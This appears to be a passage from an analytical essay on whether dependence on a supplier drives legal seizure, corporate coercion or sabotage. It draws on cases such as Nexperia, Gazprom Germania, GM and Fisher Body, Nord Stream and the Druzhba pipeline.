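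In December 2025 the Chinese arm told customers that it could operate on its own throughout 2026, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*. By August 2026 its top executive claimed that it was making its chips from larger, 12-inch wafers, less than 11 months after it lost its European supply. He was quoted in the state-run China Daily (Zhang Jie's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026)), so the claim may be exaggerated. If it is broadly true, much of the mutual dependence that Karremans wanted to preserve is gone.

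On 11 February 2026, the Enterprise Chamber kept its earlier measures in place and ordered a formal investigation into how Nexperia had been run. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* states that the minister's order played no role in this decision. In August, a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia assets worth 2.14 billion yuan (about €270 million).

The Enterprise Chamber went further on 11 November, ordering Wingtech, Zhang and Nexperia's Chinese arm to stop interfering with Nexperia's business, according to Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026). Wingtech had asked the Dongguan court to order an end to the Dutch investigation or, failing that, to give Wingtech all of Nexperia's shares for free. The Dutch judges told Wingtech to withdraw both claims within a week. Most of the new obligations carry fines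 of €5 million per day or violation, up to €100 million each and €300 million in total, according to Wingtech's account in Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

The same ruling allows the court-appointed officials to look for investors to buy a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. Wingtech says the officials had already proposed letting it keep the Chinese companies and selling control of the rest to outsiders, and it calls this expropriation. The officials deny that they are trying to expropriate Wingtech or are currently preparing a majority sale. A majority sale would make Wingtech's temporary loss of control permanent. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

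The takeover has so far kept Nexperia's factories in Europe but broken up its supply chain. The company lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries in late 2025 and recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). The losses equal about 58% of its $2.04 billion revenue that year. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace capacity in Dongguan, China.

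Brooks's argument that an invader captures only some stages of production also applies to a government that takes control by court order. In the threshold formula, losing a plant that handled 70% of shipments would lower s to about 0.3, at least until replacement capacity is ready. With the values used above for a legal takeover, the threshold would drop from 0.71 to about 0.24. A low-cost, lawful seizure of a chipmaker can therefore be about as hard to justify as the invasion in the earlier example.

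### American pressure

Some critics think the Dutch government acted to please Washington. The United States had put Wingtech on its Entity List of companies subject to export restrictions in December 2024. On 12 June 2025, American officials told the Dutch that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive was a problem. According to minutes quoted by the court, the Americans said, "It is almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced." At the end of September, the United States extended its restrictions to companies majority-owned by listed firms, which included Nexperia. Van Gerven (2025) points out in *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* that Karremans issued his order one day after this became clear.

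Jacobin's *The Dutch Confronted China. It Didn’t Go Well* (2025) adds that the Dutch government backed down as soon as the Trump administration changed its position. Shortly before Karremans suspended his order, the United States agreed to suspend the new rule for a year. But the same US-China agreement reopened Chinese exports, so the timing fits Karremans's explanation equally well.

Karremans told parliament that he had acted without instructions from any country. His order gives this some support. The Americans wanted a new chief executive and more separation from Wingtech, according to Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (2025), but the order provided neither. It was aimed at asset transfers, for which there is independent evidence. People close to the matter told reporters that Zhang intended to move equipment and patents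 to China (Bloomberg's *Nexperia Ex-CEO Plan to Move Machines Spurred Dutch Seizure*). Zhang's lawyer disclosed that Nexperia had explored selling its European factories to avoid the American blacklist, according to IO+'s *Dutch court orders investigation over Nexperia's conduct* (2026). However, the court removed Zhang, as the Americans wanted, in a case that the Dutch state had joined.

The two explanations are more compatible than either side suggests. The court found indications that Zhang had changed the company's strategy because he expected sanctions. American pressure therefore seems to have made it more likely that production would leave Europe, and Europe's need for the chips made that loss serious enough for the Dutch government to risk a quarrel with China. American pressure probably also determined when the government acted. We can't know whether Karremans would have acted without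 the American rule, but he had been able to act for some time. In the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the opposition politician Laurens Dassen complained that the minister had been warned in June and had intervened too late.

Bulgaria faced a similar problem in November 2025. American sanctions on the Russian oil company Lukoil threatened to shut down its refinery at Burgas, the country's main source of fuel, so the government appointed a special manager to run it. The sanctions prompted the move, but Bulgaria would have had little reason to act if it could have done without the refinery.

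### Russian energy firms and British Steel

Germany's takeovers in 2022 went better. Gazprom Germania, a German subsidiary of the Russian state gas company, traded gas and owned the storage site at Rehden, which had about a fifth of Germany's gas storage capacity. At the end of March, Gazprom tried to give up the subsidiary through an obscure transfer of ownership, and the supposed new owner ordered its liquidation. On 4 April, the German government made its energy regulator, the Federal Network Agency, the subsidiary's trustee.

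In May Russia banned deliveries to Gazprom Germania and its subsidiaries. The company had to buy gas elsewhere at much higher prices, using billions of euros in loans from the German state. Germany nationalized it in November. By then the Rehden storage site, which Gazprom had left nearly empty in the spring, was more than 90% full. The takeover did not keep Russian gas flowing, but it prevented the collapse of a major trader and let the government fill Rehden. Poland also took over a company linked to Gazprom, according to the Associated Press report *Dutch court orders investigation into chipmaker Nexperia and upholds Chinese CEO's suspension*, published by AM 920 The Answer.

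In September 2022 Germany also put Rosneft Deutschland, a subsidiary of a Russian oil company, under trusteeship. It controlled about 12% of German refining capacity, including most of the refinery at Schwedt, which supplies the Berlin region. Germany had chosen to stop buying Russian pipeline oil by the end of the year, and Rosneft had little interest in helping Schwedt switch to other crude. After the switch the refinery ran well below capacity for a time, but the Berlin region did not run out of fuel. The replacement oil came through the ports of Rostock and Gdańsk, and later also from Kazakhstan. Germany renewed the trusteeship repeatedly, and Rosneft remained the owner.

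In Britain, the Chinese company Jingye owned British Steel, whose two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe were the last in the country that made steel from iron ore. In early 2025 Jingye planned to close them and stopped buying enough raw materials. A blast furnace can be ruined if it cools without a careful shutdown. On Saturday 12 April, Parliament met and passed a law that let ministers direct the company, order materials and keep the furnaces running.

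The furnaces kept running, at a cost to the government of more than £1 million a day. But Scunthorpe still depended on imported ore and coking coal, and Britain could have imported steel instead. Around 2,700 jobs were also at risk, so a government would have had reason to save the plant even if nobody had urgently needed its steel. This makes the case weaker evidence for the effect of dependence than the German cases.

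| Case | What the government feared | Legal tool | Supply afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gazprom Germania, 2022 | Collapse of a gas trader and storage owner | Trusteeship, then nationalization | Kept up with expensive replacement gas |
| Rosneft Deutschland, 2022 | Refineries unable to operate after the switch from Russian oil | Trusteeship | Kept up, with lower output at Schwedt for a time |
| British Steel, 2025 | Closure of the last blast furnaces | Emergency law | Kept up at public expense |
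| Nexperia, 2025 | Loss of European wafer production | Ministerial veto and court-ordered management | Shortages, then a divided company |

Germany and Britain could buy gas, crude oil or iron ore from other sellers for the plants they had taken over. Nexperia, however, needed a particular factory in China to finish its chips, and the Chinese government could cut off access to it within days. Legal control was therefore most useful where the plant was hard to replace but its inputs were easy to buy.

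### Why oil producers nationalize

Most research on legal seizure concerns a different kind of government, one that takes over foreign companies that extract its oil. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) examined nationalizations around the world from 1960 to 2006 and found that governments nationalized more often when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak.

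In their model, nationalization is wasteful because a state company runs the fields less efficiently, but a high oil price can still make it attractive to the government. Suppose a foreign company pumps 100 barrels and pays the government $20 on each, or $2,000 in all. A state company would pump only 70 barrels, at a cost of $40 each. At a price of $60 a barrel it would earn $1,400, so the government does better by taxing the foreign company. At $100 it would earn $4,200, which is more than the tax brings in. Real taxes usually rise with the price, which weakens the temptation to nationalize but may not remove it. Strong courts and legislatures can also hold a government to its promises.

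Import dependence plays no part when a government nationalizes the production of oil it already owns in the ground, because it wants the revenue. Iran's nationalization of 1951 is an example. The European takeovers, by contrast, happened in countries with strong institutions, and the Dutch and German governments acted mainly to protect supply. A study that counted all legal seizures together would include many by governments that had no need to import what they seized, so it could easily miss an effect of dependence.

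### Whether dependence predicts legal seizure

Dependence probably predicts legal seizure better than it predicts war. Germany and the Netherlands took legal control of companies they needed when they had no realistic prospect of taking anything by force. Legal control was far easier than force, and states with no military reach could use it. In each case, the country had already been dependent for several years, and the government acted only when the owner, sanctions or the government's own change of supplier put a plant at risk. This is close to Copeland's argument that dependence matters when a state expects to lose access.

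The most dependent customer is not always the one that seizes the supplier. The Netherlands makes hardly any passenger cars, and the carmakers that needed Nexperia's chips were mostly in Germany, Japan and other countries. The Dutch government was able to act because Nexperia's headquarters was in Nijmegen, which gave it jurisdiction. When Japan seized Dutch oil in early 1942, by contrast, the target depended on where its army could reach.

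The cases in the table were also picked by their outcome, so they can't show how often dependent governments intervene. In April 2025, the same month as the British Steel law, Scotland's only refinery, at Grangemouth, stopped processing crude oil. A joint venture between Ineos and the Chinese company PetroChina owned it. The British government could have legislated there too, but it let the refinery close, and the site became a terminal for imported fuel. Britain could import refined fuel fairly easily, which fits the claim about dependence, but it could have imported steel too. A fair test would have to include every foreign-owned plant that was about to close or move abroad, and compare those that were hard to replace with those that were not.

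## Firms that depend on a powerful supplier

A carmaker that runs short of chips can buy shares in its supplier, sign a contract that a court will enforce, or start making the chips itself, but unlike a state, it can't send troops or pass an emergency law. In *The External Control of Organizations*, Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) examined how organisations deal with such outside constraints. Their account became known as resource dependence theory.

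*Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) traces the theory's idea of power to the sociologist Richard Emerson. A supplier has power over a customer if it controls something that the customer values and can't get elsewhere. The customer may also have power over the supplier. In the 1920s, for instance, General Motors needed car bodies from Fisher Body, but Fisher Body had no other buyer of comparable size.

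### How firms reduce their dependence

Hillman, Withers and Collins (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, list five responses that Pfeffer and Salancik proposed: mergers, joint ventures and other partnerships, seats on the board, political action, and a change of chief executive. Davis and Cobb summarize the theory as advising managers to choose the response that constrains them least. A firm with a single supplier should first look for a second one. If that fails, it can form an alliance, which may include a long-term contract or a small shareholding. It can also offer the supplier a seat on its board or, as a last resort, buy the supplier. In Kelanic's account, states choose among oil strategies in much the same way, and adopt the expensive ones only when they are very vulnerable.

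None of the five responses involves force. But Pfeffer and Salancik mainly wanted to explain mergers and shared directors, so their list is not evidence that firms never use force.

Drees and Heugens combined the results of 147 studies in *Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory*. The table gives their estimates in standard deviations. The first figure, for example, means that a rise of one standard deviation in dependence goes with a rise of 0.08 standard deviations in shared directors. Autonomy means a firm's freedom to make decisions without outside interference.

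| Response | Link with dependence | Link with later autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared directors | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Alliances | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Joint ventures | 0.07 | none found |
| Making the input in-house | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Mergers | 0.09 | none found |

Dependent firms use all five responses more than other firms do, but the links are weak. A firm's dependence is a poor predictor of which response it will choose, or whether it will respond at all. Firms showed no gain in autonomy from mergers and joint ventures, perhaps because these lock a firm into one partner.

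The evidence on shared directors also needs careful reading. Davis and Cobb point out that early studies compared whole industries, and some reported that competitors shared many directors, a practice American law has banned since 1914. These "competitors" were probably firms such as drug makers and paint makers, grouped in one broad chemicals industry. By the 1990s, major buyers and suppliers rarely shared directors. A supplier's executive is an awkward choice for a buyer's board because directors owe loyalty to the company whose board they sit on.

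### Why the weaker firm can't simply buy the stronger one

If dependence drove firms to take over their suppliers, the most dependent customers should be the most eager to buy. They may well be, but they can only buy a supplier if its owner is willing to sell.

Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), in *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint absorption*, distinguished mutual dependence, the sum of two parties' dependence on each other, from power imbalance, the difference between the two. Pfeffer and Salancik had treated them as one concept. If a customer's dependence on its supplier scores 5 and the supplier's dependence on the customer scores 4, mutual dependence is 9 and the imbalance is 1. If the supplier's score is 1 instead, mutual dependence falls to 6 and the imbalance rises to 4. In data on mergers between American public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000, mutual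 dependence made mergers more likely and power imbalance made them less likely.

The stronger firm profits from the imbalance and would lose that profit in a merger. Suppose a supplier can charge a customer $20 million a year more than it could if the customer had alternatives. A merger would save the customer $20 million, but the supplier's owners would want at least that much in compensation, leaving nothing to cover the cost of merging. Suppose instead that the two firms need each other equally, and each spends $10 million a year on spare stock and legal disputes because it fears the other will let it down. A merger would then save $20 million that they could share. Gulati and Sytch (2007) similarly describe Casciaro and Piskorski as arguing that one-sided and mutual dependence both give the weaker firm a reason to merge, but only mutual dependence helps it overcome the stronger firm's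 resistance.

Ahern and Harford (2014) also find more mergers between industries that trade heavily with each other. The finding on imbalance is less secure, because Drees and Heugens report that imbalance and mutual dependence have almost the same positive effect, with an average correlation of 0.10 for each. But that average covers alliances and shared directors as well as mergers. A powerful supplier might sign an alliance with a customer but never agree to be bought by it, so both results can be right.

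Regulators and other customers can also stop a purchase. In 2020 the chip designer Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, whose designs it licensed, for $40 billion. Arm's owner wanted to sell, but many of Nvidia's rivals relied on the same designs and objected. The US Federal Trade Commission sued to block the deal, which collapsed in February 2022. Rather like the protector in the model of Battiston and colleagues, the regulators had more reason to step in because so many others needed the supplier.

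Being the weaker party may also hurt less than the theory implies. Gulati and Sytch studied how two American carmakers dealt with their suppliers. The carmakers did better where they and a supplier depended heavily on each other, partly because the two sides worked together more closely and shared better information. The carmakers' results were no worse where the supplier had more power, but they were worse where the carmaker did. Carmakers had spent decades playing suppliers off against each other to gain that power.

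### Hold-up and the case of Fisher Body

A firm may have several possible suppliers before it builds a factory and only one afterwards. *The holdup game* (2020) quotes the economist Victor Goldberg, who wrote in 1976 that once the relationship has begun, competition no longer fully restrains the supplier, which can then "hold up" the customer. Hold-up means exploiting a partner's investment that has little use outside the relationship. If a press earns $10 million a year stamping bodies for one carmaker and could earn only $3 million elsewhere, the carmaker can take up to $7 million a year from the press's owner before the owner would do better by leaving. Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, calls the sum at risk a quasi-rent.

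Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian argued in 1978 that the danger of hold-up leads firms to merge. Their example, GM's purchase of Fisher Body, became the standard case in economics.

GM agreed in 1917 to buy nearly all of Fisher Body's output at cost plus 17.6%. In 1919 it bought 60% of the shares for $27.6 million and signed a ten-year contract on similar terms. For five years GM could vote the shares only with the agreement of Fisher's side, so the purchase did not give it control. In 1926 it bought the remaining 40%.

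On Klein's account, demand for closed cars then grew much faster than expected, and Fisher Body exploited the contract. Because it earned a margin on every cost, it used too much labour and put its plants far from GM's. A body that cost $100 to make brought a profit of $17.60. If waste raised the cost to $120, the profit rose to $21.12 and GM's bill rose from $117.60 to $141.12. GM ended the abuse by buying the company.

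Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, examined the records and concluded that no hold-up had occurred. Between 1922 and 1925 Fisher Body built new body plants in eight locations, each near a GM plant. The Fisher brothers, who ran the company, were also rising inside GM, which would have been odd if they were cheating it. Fred Fisher joined GM's board in 1921, two of his brothers followed in 1924, and one of them became head of Cadillac in 1925.

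Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, accepts that the plants built from 1922 to 1924 stood next to GM's but still thinks there was a hold-up. Fisher Body had made clear in 1922 that it was reluctant to build there, and Klein argues that it could use this threat in negotiations without carrying it out. Some support comes from Alfred Sloan, GM's president, who later testified that Fisher Body's unwillingness to invest in the plants "handicapped us considerably". Coase replies that the quarrel was over who should pay for the plants, and that customers normally paid for equipment that served only them. GM did pay for the Tarrytown plant.

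Coase is clearly right about where the plants were. Klein's later version may be true, but it is much harder to test because a successful threat looks just like ordinary bargaining over the cost of a factory.

GM's first purchase fits the claim about dependence fairly well, whoever is right about the 1920s. In 1919 Fisher Body had just received a very large order from Ford and was planning a joint company with another carmaker, Willys-Overland. GM's finance committee thought it could not risk letting the Fishers leave when their contract ended. Like the states in Copeland's theory, GM acted when it began to doubt its future supply. But it made an offer, which the Fishers had at first declined to consider, and accepted terms that left them in charge.

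By 1926, GM and Fisher Body also needed each other. Fisher Body's directors warned shareholders that GM would be free to make its own bodies or buy them elsewhere once the contract ended in 1929. Casciaro and Piskorski would expect such mutual dependence to lead to a merger.

Full ownership of the plants did not end GM's dependence, because the company still needed the people who knew how to run them. In 1934 the Fisher brothers threatened to leave together, which William du Pont called "almost a hold up", according to *The holdup game*. Brooks makes a similar point about skilled workers after a conquest.

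Specialised investment does not always lead to a merger. GM was the main customer of A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee maker of car frames, and much of Smith's equipment was specific to GM's cars. Coase found that the two firms stayed on good terms for decades. Customers could reduce the risk on both sides by buying the specialised equipment themselves and leaving it in the supplier's plant.

### Carmakers and AI developers as chip buyers

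In spring 2020, carmakers expected a long slump and cancelled chip orders. Chipmakers gave the freed capacity to laptop and phone makers. When car sales recovered sooner than expected, carmakers had to wait months for chips, and in 2021 they built millions fewer vehicles than planned.

Carmakers had little leverage over the largest contract chipmaker, TSMC in Taiwan, because car chips brought in less than 5% of its revenue. GM and Ford gave scarce chips to their most profitable models, left out some features, and parked unfinished vehicles until parts arrived. Tesla rewrote software so that its cars could use chips that were easier to find. Later, to secure future supply, GM reserved capacity at the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries in 2023, and the Japanese parts maker Denso bought a minority stake in TSMC's subsidiary in Japan. Nearly all of these responses are among the less constraining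 ones on Pfeffer and Salancik's list.

AI developers have more money and depend on both Nvidia, which designs most of their chips, and TSMC, which makes them. They have responded to their dependence on Nvidia mainly by finding or creating alternatives. Google has used its own AI chips since 2015, and Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have designed their own too. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's chips, and OpenAI announced a plan to design its own with Broadcom. OpenAI added another supplier, Cerebras, in January 2026.

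OpenAI's deals with its chip suppliers are what one would expect if a powerful firm does not let its dependent customers buy it. In September 2025 Nvidia, the dominant supplier, signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. The next month OpenAI agreed to buy large numbers of chips from AMD, a smaller rival of Nvidia that needed OpenAI's business, and received the right to acquire up to about 10% of AMD if it met certain targets.

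These alternatives do much less to reduce dependence on TSMC, which makes the AI chips of Google, Amazon, AMD and Cerebras as well as Nvidia's. Other manufacturers exist, and Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract with Samsung in July 2025, but moving an advanced design to another factory takes years of work. Large buyers also pay for priority. By late October 2025 Nvidia had committed about $50 billion to future inventory and manufacturing capacity. Prepayment protects a buyer against rival buyers, but not against a blockade or an earthquake that stops the factory.

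### Coercion between firms

Firms sometimes coerce their suppliers. Andrew Carnegie's steelworks burned coke from the H. C. Frick Coke Company, in which his side held most of the shares. When Henry Clay Frick resisted a low fixed price for coke, Carnegie put his own men on the coke company's board in January 1900 and imposed the price. Frick sued, and the two sides settled that spring by merging the steel and coke companies.

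In August 2016 two German parts makers stopped delivering to Volkswagen in a dispute over a cancelled contract. Volkswagen had to halt production of the Golf, and the stoppages affected more than 27,000 workers. It won a court order for delivery and prepared to enforce it, possibly by having bailiffs collect the parts, but the two sides settled first.

Carnegie used his shares and Volkswagen went to court, and both methods leave public records. Sabotage is a crime that a firm would try to pass off as an accident, and a supplier that still wanted the firm's business might keep quiet about it. A lack of recorded cases would therefore prove little. If outsiders learned of one such act in ten, and twenty took place, there would be a 12% chance that none came to light.

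Sabotage by customers is probably rare, because a customer that damages its supplier's factory loses parts it needs, and its managers risk prison. This reasoning is weaker for a firm that has a second source when its competitors do not, because the damage would hurt the competitors more.

### Why firms turn to the state

A government can lawfully do much that a firm can't, such as order deliveries, restrict exports or pay for a new factory, and taxpayers bear most of the cost. In the threshold formula, C is zero for a firm that pays none of the cost of coercion, which raises the threshold from 0.26 to 0.56 with the original numbers. If trade has a 40% chance of continuing, the firm would gain from coercion, but its government, which has to pay for it, should reject it.

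In January 2021, after appeals from German carmakers, Germany's economy minister wrote to his Taiwanese counterpart asking for help with car chips. The American and Japanese governments also approached Taiwan. The Taiwanese government asked TSMC to help, and TSMC raised its output of car chips. American carmakers lobbied for subsidies, and the CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $2 billion for the older types of chip that they and the armed forces use.

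Firms also ask governments for help when they have no supply to protect. Davis and Cobb describe a Michigan property company that persuaded the state legislature to block an unwanted takeover. They also mention the alleged role of the American conglomerate ITT in the Chilean coup of 1973. ITT owned most of Chile's telephone company and feared losing it, so it was defending property, as the oil company at Abadan was.

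Requests like these make it harder to count attacks by states. A government may appear to need an input that only a few of its firms need, and those firms may have overstated the danger because someone else would pay. When a state takes control of a supplier, as happened at Nexperia, researchers should therefore find out which firms asked for it and what they stood to gain.

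## Sabotage of pipelines, power supply and data centres

To test whether dependence leads to sabotage, we have to know who the attackers were, and records of their identity are poor. A saboteur can stay anonymous or let someone else take the blame, whereas anyone who seizes a factory has to run it, so the public soon learns who took it.

### What the databases record

Researchers in Switzerland built the Energy Infrastructure Attack Database, one of the few systematic records of such attacks. *Research Note on the Energy Infrastructure Attack Database (EIAD)*, published in 2013, counts an average of nearly 400 attacks a year by non-state armed groups over the previous decade, up from well under 200 before 1999. The attackers wanted to air grievances, put pressure on a government, damage its economy, or make money from theft and ransoms.

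Attacks on energy infrastructure come in waves. Giroux's *Energy Infrastructure Attack Database (EIAD)* lists Colombia from 1999 to 2002, Iraq from 2003 to 2007, Nigeria from 2006 to 2009, and Afghanistan and Pakistan from 2011. According to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *What attacks on oil pipelines have in common with epidemics*, attacks on energy sites soon follow the outbreak of an armed conflict. Colombia, Iraq and Nigeria all export oil, and most of the attackers there were domestic insurgents or criminals rather than foreign customers.

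The database doesn't show what share of attacks came from enemy states or from customers. According to The IT Law Wiki, it covers only attackers that are not states. The published motives do not include a customer's fear for its supply. Customers may still have carried out some of the attacks, and 1% of the total would be about four a year. A researcher could check by looking up the attackers in a random sample of 300 attacks. If none were customers, the true share would be below 1% with about 95% confidence.

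*All 2022–2024 cyberattacks on energy infrastructure at a glance* (pv magazine, 2026), a newer count of attacks on energy companies, reports that most attackers still wanted money, although political motives were becoming more common. Attackers can extort money from a power company without depending on its electricity.

Leaving out states matters a great deal because some of the heaviest attacks on energy are acts of war. Malikussaid and Sutiyo (2025), in *The Impact of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict on the Cloud Computing Risk Landscape*, cite a February 2025 damage assessment in which the number of damaged or destroyed energy assets in Ukraine was 70% higher than in the previous assessment. Russia did that damage as Ukraine's enemy and did not rely on Ukrainian power. We have to examine attacks by states case by case.

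### Abqaiq in 2019

On 14 September 2019, drones and missiles hit Saudi Arabia's oil-processing plant at Abqaiq and the oil field at Khurais. The attack cut Saudi output by 5.7 million barrels a day, which was more than half of the country's production and over 5% of the world's supply.

The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen and receives weapons from Iran, claimed responsibility for the attack. The United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. United Nations experts later concluded that the Houthis had not launched it and that the weapons were of Iranian origin. Iran has always denied responsibility.

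If Iran carried out the attack, the attacker was a seller that had lost most of its export sales. American sanctions had cut its crude exports from about 2.5 million barrels a day in early 2018 to a few hundred thousand. Iranian leaders had warned that if Iran could not export oil, other countries in the region would not either.

Iran was also a rival producer, but it had little to gain from a higher price. If it was still selling 300,000 barrels a day at $60, a 15% price rise would have earned it an extra $2.7 million a day, while the sanctions were costing it more than $120 million a day in lost sales. Pressure on Washington to relax the sanctions is therefore a much better explanation.

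The attack did little harm to Saudi Arabia's customers. The price of crude rose by about 15% on the first day of trading but returned to its earlier level within about two weeks. Saudi Arabia kept exporting from its stocks and repaired most of the damage within weeks. Its main Asian buyers, China, Japan, India and South Korea, left the response to others.

### Nord Stream in 2022

The explosions of 26 September 2022 wrecked three of the four Nord Stream lines, which ran under the Baltic Sea from Russia to Germany. Russia, the supplier, was suspected first. It blamed Britain and the United States, which competes with Russia in selling gas. German investigators came to suspect Ukraine, Russia's enemy. None of these suspects was a customer that relied on the gas.

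In December 2025, Germany's Federal Court of Justice found it highly probable that a foreign state had ordered and directed the attack, with the mainly political aim of stopping Russian gas deliveries to Germany. The court was deciding whether to keep a suspect in custody, so it needed only strong suspicion and did not rule on his guilt.

Federal prosecutors charged the suspect, Serhii Kuznietsov, a former Ukrainian officer, on 1 July 2026. They say he and six others acted on the orders of Ukrainian state authorities (Ford, 2026, *Nord Stream blast ordered by Ukraine, say German prosecutors*). The prosecutors say the attackers wanted to end gas deliveries through the pipelines for good and deprive Russia of income for its war. Kuznietsov denies involvement. Ukraine's prosecutor general also denied that the country was involved and proposed a joint investigation with Germany (Taha, 2026, *Ukraine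 denies involvement in Nord Stream blasts*).

Serhiy Kuznetsov's trial opened in Hamburg on 14 October. His lawyers argue that Russia had used the Nord Stream pipelines to exert political and economic pressure (*Trial defence says Russia used Nord Stream pipelines as 'weapon'*, 2026). They also call the pipelines a legitimate target (Babel, *The trial of Ukrainian Serhiy Kuznetsov*). Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) had already rejected a version of this argument, reasoning that the right to damage an enemy's property in war does not extend to objects that directly serve civilians, even if the enemy spends the income from them on its army.

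Digi24's *Procesul Nord Stream* reports that the Hamburg court in the autumn dismissed an objection that Ukrainian secrecy rules prevented Kuznietsov from defending himself. Kyiv Independent's *Germany puts Ukrainian on trial over Nord Stream sabotage* reports that a second suspect is in custody in Croatia after a Polish court refused to extradite him. The Russian news agency Prime (2026) reports that the court has scheduled hearings until June 2027, so a verdict may be many months away.

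KSAT's *A former Ukrainian officer goes on trial over sabotage of Nord Stream* (2026) notes that Nord Stream 1 had once carried about half of Germany's annual gas supply, but Russia had shut it down before the explosions, and Nord Stream 2 had never opened. The explosions therefore did not reduce Germany's gas supply that week, but they removed its option of buying through those lines again. A saboteur who wanted to stop a future reconciliation between Germany and Russia would have valued removing that option.

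Ukraine may have had a commercial motive too, since Nord Stream let Russia sell gas to Germany without paying Ukraine for transit. The prosecutors' published account doesn't mention it, and by 2022 the war was a much stronger motive. Germany, the largest customer, issued arrest warrants and kept supplying Ukraine with weapons.

### The Druzhba pipeline and Hungary

The Druzhba pipeline carries Russian oil west, and its southern branch crosses Ukraine to Hungary and Slovakia. Ukraine controlled part of the route while at war with the supplier. In August 2025, Ukrainian drones struck the system inside Russia at least three times and stopped deliveries for about two weeks in total, according to S&P Global's *Hungary vows to fast-track crude pipeline with Serbia after Druzhba drone attacks* (2025).

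By striking the Druzhba pipeline, Ukraine mainly wanted to hurt Russia's oil industry, but it may also have wanted to pressure Hungary, which was obstructing Ukraine's entry into the European Union. Druzhba means "friendship", and the German broadcaster DW quotes President Volodymyr Zelenskyy as saying that the existence of the friendship now depended on Hungary's position. Hungary's foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, complained that the strikes harmed Hungary far more than Russia.

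Szijjártó had some leverage because Hungary was Ukraine's largest supplier of electricity, as he points out in Kyiv Independent's *'Outrageous'— Hungary condemns Ukrainian drone strike on Russia's Druzhba pipeline*. Saudi Gazette's *Hungary threatens Kyiv with electricity cut after Ukrainian attacks* (2025) calls another of his remarks a thinly veiled threat to cut off that supply. But he also said that Hungary would not let anyone draw it into the war, according to TRT World's *Hungary says won't be dragged into war after attack on pipeline*. Hungary kept supplying electricity and said it would speed up a planned oil pipeline link with Serbia.

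Oil stopped flowing again on 27 January 2026. Ukraine said a Russian strike had damaged the pipeline on Ukrainian territory, while Szijjártó accused Ukraine of withholding the electricity needed to restart it (The Straits Times, *Russia attack knocked out pipeline carrying its own oil to Europe*). If Ukraine's account is right, Russia damaged a route that earned it money, presumably as part of its wider campaign against Ukrainian energy. Hungary blamed Ukraine, which controlled the route, rather than Russia, its supplier.

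This time Hungary went further by stopping diesel sales to Ukraine and blocking a €90 billion EU loan to the country. In March its authorities also seized cash and gold from the vans of a Ukrainian state bank. Hungary said it suspected money laundering, while Ukraine called the seizure robbery. If the oil dispute motivated the seizure, then a dependent customer did seize property, but it took it from the transit country rather than its supplier, and the property could not restore the flow of oil.

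Hungary was less vulnerable than its reliance on Russian crude suggests, because the Adria pipeline from Croatia could also supply it. Mediafax's *Ungaria și Slovacia au rămas fără petrolul rusesc* reports that Russia's share of Hungary's crude had risen from 61% to 86% since 2021, while Russia's share of the EU's crude had fallen from 26% to about 3%. Hungarian ministers said Adria was too small and too expensive, but Croatia's economy minister said those claims were completely untrue. When Russian deliveries stopped, Hungary asked Croatia to let Russian oil through Adria.

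Hungary's army was also far weaker than Ukraine's, so the case provides little evidence about what a stronger customer would do. It does show how a customer can retaliate by withholding its own exports. Ukraine relied on Hungary for electricity and diesel, so Hungary could respond to a cut-off by halting those supplies, at much less risk than by attacking.

In July, after deliveries had resumed, the Russian politician Sergei Mironov called for Russia to stop them because Hungary's defence minister had spoken of closing the door to the Russians (Jucan, 2026, *Ungaria, amenințată de la Moscova cu închiderea conductei de petrol*). Ukrainian strikes have continued. Zoria (2026), in *A diesel tank burns at Transneft’s Druzhba hub*, describes one on a Druzhba hub in October, and Cedar News' *Bejelentette Ukrajna* (2026) reports the Ukrainian military's claim that it hit another hub, in Tatarstan,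 on 19 November.

### Energy sites and data centres in the Gulf

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran struck energy sites in Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait. Strategic Energy Map estimates that Qatar lost about 17% of its capacity to make liquefied natural gas, or around 3% of the world's supply, for three to five years. Israel hit South Pars, Iran's largest gas field.

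Iran's allies joined the attacks. The Houthis struck the Saudi refinery at Jazan, and drones from Iraq hit Abqaiq in July. In September drones from Iraq also shut the pipeline that carries Saudi oil to the Red Sea, the main route around the closed Strait of Hormuz. By the end of the month it was running again at about half capacity. The losses affected customers across Asia. The attackers wanted to make the war expensive for the United States and for the governments that hosted its forces, and did not need the oil or gas they destroyed.

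On 1 March Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing firm Careem reported disruption, and Amazon advised its customers to move their work to other regions. Iranian media linked the Bahrain strike to such centres' support for the American military. Iran was not an Amazon customer, because American sanctions bar it from most American cloud services.

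A bank can move its software to another region much more easily than an oil company can move a refinery, because the bank can copy its data in advance. Malikussaid and Sutiyo describe how Ukraine changed its rules so that it could keep government data in clouds abroad, out of reach of Russian attacks. AI training is harder to move, since few other sites have enough spare chips.

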